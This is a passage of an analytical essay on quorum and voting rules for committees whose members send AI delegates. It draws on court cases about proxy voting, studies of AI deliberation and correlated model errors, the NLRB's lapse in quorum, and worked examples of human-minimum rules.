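A win for the other side would have supported counting some AI delegates as present, but not others. Graves could argue that nearly the whole House took part because each absent member had personally decided how to vote. That reasoning also applies to an AI messenger, and fairly well to a delegate with fixed instructions, but not to a delegate free to decide, because its principal has made no decision on the motion. Counting such delegates would come close to the minority rule that both sides said the clause was meant to prevent.

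The courts have left open whether members who attend by live video count as present. Raymond reports that the court requires members to be physically present, but the holding Wilson states at the start of the opinion is narrower and says only that proxies cannot help to establish a quorum. In his earlier dissent, Wilson set aside real-time participation by videoconference as a question the case did not present. William Peterson, the Texas Solicitor General, told the full court that the state was not necessarily arguing against virtual attendance.

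This also weakens the government's most practical argument. Janda warned that a physical-presence rule might stop Congress from acting in an emergency if most members could not reach one place, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fifth Circuit grills DOJ on legality of House’s pandemic-era proxy voting policy*. Attendance by video would solve much of that problem without proxies. Similarly, a committee could let a busy member dial in for twenty minutes before it considers letting her send an agent.

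The case also shows why attendance records should be specific. American courts normally treat a signed and enrolled bill as conclusive proof that Congress passed it, and the government argued that this settled the case. Both the panel and the full court disagreed, because the parties did not dispute the facts. The Congressional Record named the members who took part by proxy, so the judges had only a question of law to answer. On a committee with four AI delegates, minutes that list only "seven present" would not show whether the quorum depended on the delegates. If the minutes mark which members attended through a delegate, anyone can check the quorum later under whatever rule turns out to apply.

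### Three hard cases

A member who joins a video call, mutes herself and lets her AI agent do the talking counts as present if she can hear the meeting and could unmute and take over. The judges in the House case discussed a similar question when Janda suggested that "attendance" meant attending to the House's business. Wilson called it preposterous to imagine members "going in and out of trances". His dissent observed that nobody had identified a quorum rule from any era that depended on legislators paying attention. The silent members in *Ballin* also counted as present.

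Her agent adds nothing to the count, because she already fills the seat. If it votes in her name while she listens, she can correct it at once, so the chair has a better reason to treat the vote as hers than if she were away. All this assumes that she is there. A connected laptop in an empty room is an absent member, and the chair can ask her to answer in her own voice before a vote. (Members who answer the roll call and then leave raise a separate problem of evasion.)

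A member who reads out words written by an AI agent is present and counts toward the quorum. Members have always been free to read out speeches drafted by somebody else, and under *Ballin* she would count even if she said nothing. A headcount cannot measure how much of the thinking is her own. A body that objects to this can require members to answer questions without help, but that would be a rule about taking part in debate.

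The answer changes if an absent member sends an assistant to read from a tablet. A person now occupies the seat, but the member is still absent. The assistant is at most her proxyholder or messenger, and a Texas director could not count toward the quorum through either. A human minimum should therefore count only members who attend themselves. If it only requires a certain number of people in the room, a committee could meet it with assistants.

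In the last case, one person supervises five delegates. Suppose she is a committee member and the delegates act for five absent colleagues. Under the Texas rule for directors, she counts as one person toward the quorum and the delegates add nothing. Under the rule for ordinary members, six votes count toward the quorum if the law accepts the delegates as proxies. If she is an outside technician and not a member, the count under the directors' rule is zero.

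A member who supervises the AI delegates of five absent members can catch a delegate that departs from its instructions, but her supervision does not replace the absent members' judgement. If she may overrule the delegates, she decides how they vote, and the absent members have in effect given her their proxies. She then controls six votes, and a committee that limits how many proxies one person may hold should apply the limit to her.

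The delegates might instead all be hers, sitting in five committees that meet at the same hour while she watches a summary of each on a screen. Under a test like Delaware's, where everyone must be able to hear everyone else, she is present in at most one meeting. When a delegate alerts her and she switches to another meeting, she becomes present there and stops being present in the one she left. Both secretaries would have to note the time, since the committee she left could lose its quorum and the one she joined could gain one.

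## Arguments for and against requiring people to attend

The four main arguments for a human minimum are that someone has to answer for the decision, that members change their minds by listening to one another, that AI delegates may all make the same mistake, and that a good guess about what a member wants does not carry her authority. The arguments against it are that delegates may be the only way some people take part at all, that requiring attendance favours members with time to spare, and that a strict quorum can stop a body from acting. Since 2025, researchers have produced some evidence on these points, mostly from strangers discussing public policy online, but none of them tested a human minimum itself.

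### Accountability

Boards and committees should act only when enough people take part, because those affected by a decision need someone to hold responsible if it is careless or dishonest. A court can order a person or a company to pay damages, and members can vote a person out. Neither remedy works on an AI agent, which has no money or seat to lose, so nobody is left to answer for a decision made mostly by agents.

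Allowing members to send AI delegates need not reduce the number of people answerable for a vote. An AI delegate always has a principal, and a body can make that person answerable for whatever the delegate does. If three committee members attend and four send delegates, seven people could be answerable for the vote, the same number as if all seven had attended.

One argument against requiring attendance is that principals can answer for their AI delegates even when absent. This works better for damages than for explanations. A member who attended can tell people why she voted for a lease and which doubts she set aside. An absent principal can produce a log of her delegate's messages, but the reasons in it are not hers. She can also make the excuse that she never expected the agent to act as it did, which is more believable if she wasn't watching. Directors, who can be personally liable, have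 more reason than most to check on their delegates. A body that relies on principals to answer for their delegates still needs some evidence that principals supervise them.

### Deliberation

Discussion before a vote is only useful if it sometimes changes members' minds, and it can't change the mind of a member who didn't hear it. Her delegate may switch its vote, but her own opinion won't change. If enough members send delegates instead of attending, the discussion can persuade very few members.

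One objection to a human minimum is that people who attend may not listen. A better objection is that a member who doesn't attend can still follow the discussion through her delegate and change her mind as a result.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested something close to this. They asked 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. On the topic of privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. Each person went through three processes in random order:

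- arguing directly in a discussion with four AI agents
- briefing an agent in an interview, after which it spoke for them in a discussion with other agents
- giving their views to a single AI system, which wrote the budget alone

Participants stated their own preferred budget before and after each process. Those who argued for themselves changed it by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for those with an agent. The difference is statistically significant but small. No group answered the question twice without going through a process in between, so part of both figures may be ordinary inconsistency. If so, the gap is larger relative to the changes the processes caused.

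Still, this is evidence against the claim that only people who attend change their minds, though it is weaker evidence about a busy committee member. The participants had set aside time for the study, and the researchers asked for their ratings three times during each process. A member who sends a delegate because she is in another meeting probably isn't following along. Even if she reads the summary that evening and changes her mind, the delegate will already have voted.

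The direct discussion was also with AI agents, so the experiment does not show what members gain from hearing other people. The argument that a human minimum helps deliberation depends most on the premise that members do gain from this.

### Habermolt

The closest thing to a working assembly of AI delegates is Habermolt, a public website where agents deliberate for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe how it works:

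1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file, its memory, which it uses in every deliberation. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it decides that it knows enough about the user's views. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, after an interview on that topic.
2. The agent writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. It can read everyone else's opinions and propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
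3. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time and works out an overall winner from the results. A late proposal goes into the middle of each existing ranking until the agents reconsider it.
4. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or proposed statement at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows each user one thing their agent did, choosing the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

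By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had revised one.

People may leave their agents unchecked because the agents are doing well. Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. But Low and Duys argue in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything. The winning statements on Habermolt are not binding. A committee member has more reason to check a delegate that is about to approve a $40,000 lease.

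The few users who made corrections often had real complaints. Some agents had turned a qualified view into an absolute one. One user, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Other agents had committed to one position and left out another that the user also held. Correcting an agent's memory changes what it does next but not the opinions it has already given elsewhere, so an active agent leaves its user with more to fix.

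These figures weaken the case for relying on principals to supervise their delegates, at least when little is at stake. They don't show whether absent people change their minds, because the platform cannot distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who has changed their mind. Low and colleagues leave the question open.

### Independence

One argument for requiring some of the voters to be people is that they are more likely to disagree for good reasons than AI delegates running on the same model. A committee of nine people is useful partly because its members make different mistakes. If one overlooks the penalty clause in a lease, another may spot it. Nine delegates running on the same model may all overlook it, in which case their unanimous vote would be closer to one opinion than to nine independent ones.

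There is strong evidence that agents built on one model tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small 2024 model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. By the standard formula for correlated errors, the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 copies made almost no difference. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent working alone.

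Much of the similarity came from the training stage that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, that stage raised the correlation between errors from 0.47 to 0.75, where 1 means the copies always fail together.

Requiring different models would reduce the correlation somewhat without involving people. Begin and colleagues found that it fell from 0.68 between copies of the same model to 0.40 between models from different families, making ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Assigning copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation to 0.44.

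However, it may be harder to get varied judgments from better models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, versus the one third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

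*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the problem. They are correlations between the models' errors, the gaps between each forecast and what happened, and when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters, including humans, are wrong in the same direction.

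A more serious objection is that these agents represented no one and answered factual questions without instructions. A delegate told to vote no will do so whichever model it runs on, and its vote will carry over any mistake the member made in choosing that instruction. Shared errors therefore matter in proportion to how much the delegate decides for itself.

Habermolt provides a partial test because its agents had principals. The opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memory files did not make opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. The sample included only 33 opinions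 from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that a general profile of someone is a poor substitute for asking her about the motion.

Even if delegates do err together, a human quorum is poorly suited to the problem. Having three people in the room does not make four identical delegates more independent, and if every vote counts equally, the four still outvote the three. Shared error is a better argument for limiting how many votes one model can decide, or for requiring members to brief their delegates on each motion. People also err together, for instance when they have all read the same misleading board paper, and neither Begin and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured how often human committees do so.

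### Legitimacy

If an AI delegate could predict its principal's vote perfectly, the people who lost the vote could still ask who had decided against them. A member's vote has authority because she cast it or chose someone to cast it for her, and an accurate forecast has no such authority. Even Low and Duys, who built a platform on predicting what people would say, acknowledge that learning someone's preference is "a long way from holding a mandate to act for them".

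The simplest answer to the objection that AI delegates lack a mandate is that their principals appointed them. The objection is much stronger against simulations that fill in votes for absent people who never asked for this. But the answer becomes less convincing as the appointment gets broader. For example, a Habermolt user who sets a schedule for her agent and leaves it to run has authorised it to speak on topics she has never heard of.

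Legitimacy also depends on whether the losing side accepts the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 181 participants to vote on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers arranged for every result to go against the participant's own view.

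The experiment had four groups of 42 to 48 people, who received one, both or neither of two treatments. About half of the participants first gave an AI interviewer a 45-minute spoken account of their lives and opinions. About half saw a chart of where other people stood on each proposal and could listen to recordings of those people describing relevant experiences.

Among people who had not given an interview, the chart and recordings had large effects, raising trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. For people who had given an interview, the same estimates imply a gain in trust of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so took losing harder. The interview mainly increased how heard people felt, by 0.51 standard deviations. The chart and recordings also raised willingness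 to abide by the decision by 0.34, though the evidence for this was weaker. Support for the policies themselves hardly changed.

No AI delegate voted in this experiment, so it provides evidence only about what helps losers accept a decision, not about whether a delegate's vote has less authority than a member's. Supporters of a human minimum can correctly point out that trust rose when participants heard real people explain themselves. Opponents can correctly reply that the participants heard recordings and that nobody had to attend anything. Some participants who saw and heard nothing of the others wondered whether they were real, a doubt that would be more reasonable at a meeting of AI delegates.

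Anthis and colleagues come closer to testing the disputed premise. On a ten-point scale, their participants rated satisfaction at 7.6 for arguing directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI system. The gap between arguing directly and sending an agent barely changed after the researchers adjusted for how accurately people thought the agent had represented them. People seem to value taking part for some reason besides accuracy, as the legitimacy argument assumes.

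The participants' fairness ratings of the two processes did not differ significantly, though. When the researchers asked them to compare an agent with a discussion among people, which they had not tried, they split evenly. All of these ratings came from the people who had agents, and outsiders affected by a board's decision might judge it differently.

### People who would otherwise be absent

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of local government proceedings, which affect many residents who have no time to attend. Agents that know those residents' preferences could attend in their place. Low and Duys imagine a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase while most of the tenants are elsewhere. In such cases, absent people without delegates would realistically go unrepresented. A delegate that conveys half of what its principal would have said is a poor substitute for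 her, but it is better than no representation.

This is a good argument against banning delegates. It is less effective against a human minimum, because a nine-member committee that requires three people can still seat six delegates. The argument applies to a minimum only when the minimum is so high that the body can't meet, or when attending members get so much extra weight that sending a delegate is pointless. For a tenants' association whose meetings nobody attends, even a minimum of one or two people could be too high.

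It also assumes that a delegate conveys its principal's views. Low and Duys warn that if people never return to correct their agents, the agents will come to reflect the company that built the underlying model. This is a realistic concern, since just 8 of 91 users made corrections. A hearing could record hundreds of residents as represented but include very little of what any of them thinks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also takes the risk of replacement seriously, and expects the law to play a key part in protecting human participation from competitive pressure.

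### Members with time to spare

A retired member can attend every meeting, while a nurse who works nights may miss most of them. If only attending members count, or their votes weigh more, decisions will lean towards what people with free time want.

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model the trade-off between the burden of attending and the quality of representation. Two members each have a preferred point on a scale, and the decision is the average of what their AI representatives put forward. Each representative starts from a general guess about what people want. The more a member tells her representative, the closer it gets to her real preference, but telling it things takes effort, and telling it everything would take infinite effort. The members choose how much to reveal, but not whether to attend. The researchers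 separately calculate what would happen if both attended, stated their preferences exactly and each bore a fixed burden.

For example, suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the AI's starting guess is 5, and the members want 7 and 9. If they attend, they settle on 8. If each tells her representative enough to move it halfway from the guess to her real preference, the representatives put forward 6 and 7, and the decision is 6.5. The model measures each member's loss as the square of her distance from the decision:

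| | Decision | Loss to the member who wants 7 | Loss to the member who wants 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attend | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both send representatives | 6.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 6.5 |

Sending representatives adds 4.5 to the total loss, so it benefits the pair only if their combined burden of attending exceeds 4.5 plus the burden of briefing the representatives. The member who wants 7 does better with representatives anyway, because the other member's representative understates what its principal wants. If the members wanted 3 and 7 instead, the representatives' errors would cancel out and the decision would be 5 with or without them.

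Chen and colleagues prove more generally that no member ever reveals everything, and that the group's combined preference loss is never lower with representatives than with direct participation. When the model also includes the effort of attending, representatives can be the better choice if that effort is large enough. Members with opposed preferences reveal more than members who agree, because each is trying to stop the other from swaying the decision.

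This gives some support to the case against a minimum, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that nothing said at the meeting changes what the members want, so it leaves out the whole benefit that the deliberation argument relies on. It also assumes that attending is equally burdensome for both members, so it cannot address unfairness between the retired member and the nurse.

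AI delegates also introduce unfairness. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the final budget if its instructions told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on any of the four other models. A member with a better model or more assertive instructions could therefore gain an advantage like the one that members with more free time have now. Nobody has compared the size of the two advantages. A body worried about the nurse could also start by changing the meeting time or letting her join by video.

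### When a missing quorum stops a body from acting

The US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides disputes between private employers, workers and unions. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when one member, Gwynne Wilcox, was fired, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). The quorum returned on January 7, 2026, according to the NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). The gap lasted a little over eleven months, with only brief interruptions.

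The resulting delays were considerable. In the financial year that ended in September 2025, the board decided 86 contested cases, 67 percent fewer than the year before, according to the NLRB's *2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. The median pending case was 245 days old, against a target of 180 or less. Workers had to wait because they cannot take these complaints to court themselves.

Bloomberg Government's *Labor Board Plucks ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Since Quorum Restored* reports that about 500 cases were waiting for the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) by October 2025. The NLRB (2026) later told Congress that, with its quorum restored, it had cut its pending caseload from 591 to 381 in about five months. Meanwhile, New York had passed a law allowing the state's labour board to step in whenever the federal board lacked a quorum, and the NLRB sued to block it.

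The rest of the agency mostly kept working, with regional offices still investigating complaints and running elections. Under rules adopted in 2011, some of the board's powers pass to other officials whenever it loses its quorum. Partly for that reason, the number of the board's procedural rulings and other minor orders fell by only 13.9 percent over the year.

AI delegates would not have given the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) a quorum. The annual report lists one sitting member and four vacancies, and a vacant seat has no member to send a delegate. A human minimum would instead go unmet when the seats are filled but too few members attend. That could happen more often, but it is easier to fix, since the absent members can attend the next meeting.

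The NLRB's experience is more useful for deciding how high to set the minimum. After January 2026 the board had three members, so losing any one of them would have stopped it again. One member's term was due to end that August, and the Senate confirmed two more nominees (Law360, *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*) shortly before then. A committee that adopts a human minimum should set it comfortably below the number of people who usually attend. It should also decide in advance what happens when too few come. For instance, the chair could handle routine business while contested motions wait for the next meeting.

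## Forms of human minimum and what each does to a vote

How high to set a human minimum also depends on what it measures. A rule can count the people who attend, compare their number with the number of delegates, or count their votes separately. A meeting that is valid under one of these rules can be unable to act under another.

The nine-member committee from the earlier example is voting on the $40,000 office lease. Three members attend, four send AI delegates and two take no part. All four delegates vote for the lease and all three people vote against it. In the formulas below, *N* is the number of seats (9), *h* is the number of members attending themselves (3), *a* is the number of delegates attending (4), and *q* is the ordinary quorum (5, a majority of the seats).

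| Rule | What it requires | Result for the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates count and vote | *h* + *a* ≥ *q* | 7 is enough; passes 4 to 3 |
| Delegates vote but do not count | *h* ≥ *q* | 3 is too few; cannot act |
| Human quorum of *k* people | *h* + *a* ≥ *q* and *h* ≥ *k* | Both hold if *k* = 3; passes 4 to 3 |
| Human-majority rule | *h* + *a* ≥ *q* and *h* > *a* | 3 is less than 4; cannot act |
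| Double majority | More than half of all votes, and more than half of the people's votes | 4 of 7 but 0 of 3; fails |
| Cap per body | At most *c* delegates vote | If *c* = 2, fails 2 to 3 |
| Cap per holder | At most *m* delegates vote for any one holder | If *m* = 2 and all four have the same holder, fails 2 to 3 |
| Matter reserved for people | *h* ≥ *k*, and more than half of the people's votes | If *k* = 3, fails 0 to 3 |

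If the committee cannot act, the lease stays undecided, not rejected. The committee also has to put off everything else on the agenda, including business that all seven would have approved.

### Rules about who attends

A human quorum is a minimum number of people, *k*, who must attend, and a body would normally add it to its ordinary quorum. If delegates can vote but don't count toward the ordinary quorum, as with proxies on Texas nonprofit boards, that quorum already works as a human minimum. With *k* = 3 the committee can act, but the lease still passes 4 to 3. For people to outnumber delegates at every meeting, *k* has to be more than half of *N*. On a nine-seat committee, five people leave only four seats for delegates. Benjamin Franklin's draft came close to this by requiring half of the members, not counting proxies.

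The human-majority rule gets the same result with fewer people. With an ordinary quorum of five, it allows a meeting of three people and two AI delegates, which a human quorum of five would not.

People who outnumber the delegates can still lose, though. Suppose four people and three delegates attend. Three of the people vote against the lease, and the fourth votes for it along with all the delegates. The lease passes 4 to 3 even though the people opposed it 3 to 1. In general, if everyone votes and the delegates vote together, they need more than (*h* − *a*)/2 people to vote with them, which means at least one here. The human-majority rule therefore stops delegates from winning without human support, but they may need only one person's vote.

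### Rules about whose votes count

A double majority addresses this directly by requiring a motion to win more than half of all votes cast and more than half of the votes cast by people. At the original meeting, where people cast three of the seven votes, a motion would need at least four yes votes, including at least two from people. The lease got four yes votes but none from people, so it would fail.

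The delegates also get a veto. If all three people wanted the lease and all four delegates opposed it, it would fail with three votes of seven. The three people need at least one delegate to vote with them, and the four delegates need at least two people.

The rule also sets no minimum for human attendance. If one person attends with four AI delegates, she casts the only human vote and can block any motion. If nobody attends, there can be no human majority, and the rules should state that the motion fails. If two of the three people present abstain, a single yes counts as unanimous human support. A body can fix the first two problems by adding a human quorum, and the third by requiring a majority of the people present instead of the people voting.

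Reserving matters for people removes the delegates' veto on those matters only. If the committee reserved contracts above $25,000, only the three people could vote on the lease, and they could approve it by two votes to one even if the delegates opposed it. The committee would need a human quorum for reserved matters. If it left the quorum at five, the three people could not decide the lease at this meeting.

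The rules on delegates should be on the reserved list. Otherwise, in a body whose rules a simple majority can amend, four delegates could abolish the human minimum by 4 to 3. Someone also has to decide which motions belong on the list. In New Zealand's Parliament, which has a comparable system for human proxies, the Speaker decides whether a question is a matter of conscience. On those questions members vote individually, and an absent member who wants to vote has to give a colleague a signed proxy. On ordinary business, a party's whip can cast votes for absent members without asking each of them.

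### Caps on delegates and proxies

New Zealand's House of Representatives also caps proxy votes, according to written evidence that its Clerk, David Wilson, gave to a British parliamentary inquiry in March 2018. On most questions, a party's leader or whip calls out all of the party's votes at once. The total can include every member within the parliamentary precincts, plus proxies for absent members up to 25 percent of the party's membership, rounded up. A party with more absentees than that has to cast fewer votes.

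If the nine-member committee were a New Zealand party, it could cast votes for at most three absent members, because 25 percent of nine is 2.25, which rounds up to three. With three members present and four absent, the party could cast six votes, and one absent member would lose hers. Under the same cap, the lease vote would be tied three to three, and a tied motion normally fails.

A cap of this kind does less damage than a quorum when too many members are away. The House keeps working, and the party with the absences pays for them in votes. The New Zealand rules have several exceptions as well:

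- A party of five or fewer members can cast proxy votes only if at least one of its members is in the precincts or is away with the Speaker's permission.
- Members who are away with the Speaker's permission, for instance to look after a baby, do not use up their party's allowance. Parliament introduced this in 2013, after a party that had run out of proxies required one of its members to stay in the precincts so that it could cast its full vote.
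- There is no limit during a state of national emergency.
- Select committees, which examine bills in detail, allow no proxies at all. Parties can send another member as a temporary replacement.

The ban in select committees is probably the most relevant of these to a deliberative body, because members work together most closely there. The 25 percent cap limits absence from Parliament but does little for discussion, since a member can comply by sitting in her office during the debate.

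It is also hard to check. Parties keep their own count of who is in the building and do not have to publish it. A parliamentary committee considered the problem in 2017 but could not agree on a new test. A body that caps AI delegates should find this easier, as long as it registers them individually and records their votes.

These are the rules as of 2018. The figure may have changed since then, because Parliament reviewed the rules in 2020 and again for 2026, according to the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission* to the latest review.

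If a committee allows only two delegates to vote and four turn up, it could choose two by drawing lots or by taking the first two to register. It could instead count all four at half a vote each, which avoids the choice but puts fractional votes in the minutes. In general, if *c* delegates are allowed to vote and a larger number *a* turn up, each would have *c*/*a* of a vote.

A cap per holder limits how many votes one proxyholder can control, much as some standards committees limit the seats of any one interest group. The holder is obvious when proxies are human. An AI delegate serves a single member, so a cap on each delegate would have no effect, and the body has to treat something else as the holder, such as the person who supervises several delegates, the company that supplies them or the model they run on.

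Suppose the cap is two delegates per model. If all four AI delegates run on one model, two of them vote and the lease fails 2 to 3. If two run on one model and two on another, all four vote and the lease passes 4 to 3.

AI products with different brand names may use the same model or give the same answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

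### Staying away as a veto

Suppose all four delegates and two of the three people now support the lease, and the third person opposes it. If she stays, she loses 6 to 1. But if the committee has a human quorum of three, she can stop it from acting by walking out, because only two people would be left.

Ordinary quorums have the same weakness. Voss, in *Quorum in the Debian Voting System*, gives an example from Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system. The quorum is 20, and 19 people have voted for option A. A twentieth voter who prefers option B does better by not voting, because her vote would meet the quorum and A would win.

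Voss considers this unlikely in practice, because Debian's 2003 leadership election drew 488 votes against a quorum of 14.4. A nine-seat committee has a much smaller margin above its quorum, and a human minimum reduces it further. Under an ordinary quorum that counts delegates, *h* + *a* − *q* + 1 attendees have to leave to stop a meeting, which is three in the example. Under a human quorum, *h* − *k* + 1 people have to leave, which is one if *k* = 3 and two if *k* = 2.

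Under the human-majority rule, a member can stop a meeting by sending a delegate to it. If four people and three delegates are attending, an absent opponent of the lease can send her own delegate, which makes four of each and ends the human majority. A member who is already there can leave and have a delegate take her place, which lowers *h* by one and raises *a* by one, so five people and three delegates become four of each. Closing the list of delegates before the meeting starts would prevent both moves.

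The chair could instead restore the human majority by excluding delegates. With three people and four delegates, the chair must exclude exactly two, because excluding one leaves three against three, and excluding three leaves four attendees, below the quorum of five. The choice of which two to exclude can decide the vote. Suppose the people split 2 to 1 against the lease and the delegates split evenly. If everyone votes, the lease fails 3 to 4. If the chair excludes the two delegates who oppose it, it passes 3 to 2, even though most of the people and most of the seven attendees oppose it. A committee that allows exclusions should set the order of exclusion beforehand, by lot or by time of registration, and apply it before anyone knows how the delegates will vote.

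Counting human supporters instead of human attendees removes most of the incentive to leave. A motion would need a majority of all votes and at least *s* yes votes from people (*Y*ₕ ≥ *s*). With *s* = 2, the lease passes with its two human supporters whether the third person votes no, abstains or goes home. However, people who stay away out of indifference have the same effect as opponents, so *s* has to be low enough for a thinly attended meeting to reach.

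Debian adopted a similar rule, which drops any option that too few voters prefer to making no decision. Voss argues against it because it can eliminate the most popular choice. In his example, 25 voters use a threshold of 20. Fifteen like B best and A second. The other ten like A best but would rather have no decision than B. A majority prefers B to A, but only 15 voters prefer B to no decision, so the rule drops B and A wins. This objection is fair when a body is choosing between several office leases, but it does not arise when members vote yes or no on one.

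### Which seats go in the total

A rule that "at least 40 percent must be people" is ambiguous because it could mean 40 percent of attendees or 40 percent of seats. The three people in the example are 43 percent of the seven attendees but only 33 percent of the nine seats.

AI members, which hold seats of their own, make the total harder to define. A Delaware board avoids the question because its directors must be natural persons, but a club might not. Suppose the committee adds two AI members, making 11 seats, and keeps a majority as its quorum. If nobody sends a delegate, the number of people it needs depends on how it treats the two new seats:

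- If it leaves them out of the calculation, it needs five people out of nine.
- If it includes them in the total but never counts them as present, it needs six people out of 11.
- If it includes them in the total and counts them as present at every meeting, it needs only four people, because the AI members supply the other two.

A 2013 Texas statute governing the board of a single local district leaves some seats out of the quorum count. Its quorum section, in the Texas Special District Local Laws Code, excludes vacant positions, directors abstaining because of a conflict of interest, and nonvoting directors. The statute was not written for AI, but the rule would suit an AI member without a vote. The AI's seat would then make it neither easier nor harder for the human members to reach a quorum.

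The same rule would work badly for delegates. Suppose the committee's four delegates may speak but not vote, and the committee treats their principals' seats as nonvoting. The total drops from nine to five, so the three people who came are a majority and make a quorum. If the four members had sent nobody, the total would have stayed at nine and the meeting would have been two people short. Sending a delegate would make it easier for a few members to act without the rest. The principals still hold voting seats even if their delegates cannot vote, so those seats should stay in the total.

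Conflicts of interest need a similar decision. If two of the nine members have a financial interest in the lease, the Texas approach reduces the total to seven and the quorum to four. A human quorum written as a fixed number stays the same, so a body with *k* = 5 would still need five of the remaining seven to attend. A delegate whose principal has a conflict should also sit out, since it would be acting for someone who is not allowed to take part.

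### How many independent votes similar delegates are worth

A cap per model rests on the argument that delegates running on one model tend to err together. The standard formula that Begin and colleagues used for their copies of one model gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of votes and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated votes to 1 for votes that are always the same. Four delegates with *r* = 0.8 give 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2 votes. Adding delegates hardly helps, because for any fixed *r* above zero the result cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 1.25.

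*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average, a measure of how much the average varies by chance. Counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the average of *n* independent votes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the chance of a yes. If every pair of votes has correlation *r*, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

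The derivation assumes that every vote has the same chance of being a yes and that every pair of votes is equally correlated. Neither will be exactly true of a real committee, but the equal-correlation assumption may not matter much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. The formula gave the nine models the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes, and a method that does not assume equal correlations gave 2.16.

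It is also easy to measure the wrong correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that accurate judges agree because they are all correct, which can look like dependence unless the calculation handles correct and incorrect cases separately. Delegates may also agree because their principals want the same thing. For a committee, *r* should describe how far the delegates depart from their principals' wishes in the same direction, which nobody seems to have measured.

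A value of 0.8 is therefore illustrative and towards the high end. It is close to the correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which probably overstate the problem. With Kohli's average of 0.39, four delegates would be worth about 1.8 votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 the committee's three people would be worth about 2.1. On any of these figures, the four delegates outvote the three people while contributing less independent judgement, or about the same amount.

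Kohli also estimated that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. He based this on samples of ten answers from people who had worked separately. Committee members who have read the same papers and heard the same debate would probably give more similar answers.

The number of effective votes alone is not enough to work out how often a majority will be right. Suppose nine delegates each have a 70 percent chance of being right about whether the lease is legal. If they were independent, the majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. With *r* = 0.8, they are worth 1.2 effective votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the majority's accuracy by putting that number into a normal curve, which gives about 68 percent. That is slightly worse than a single delegate, which suggests the curve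 is a poor fit for so few votes.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a different pattern with the same correlation, in which all the agents copy one answer with probability *r* and otherwise decide independently. The majority is then right in 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74 percent of cases. The majority's accuracy depends on how the shared errors fall around the halfway line, which can differ between two groups with the same *r*.

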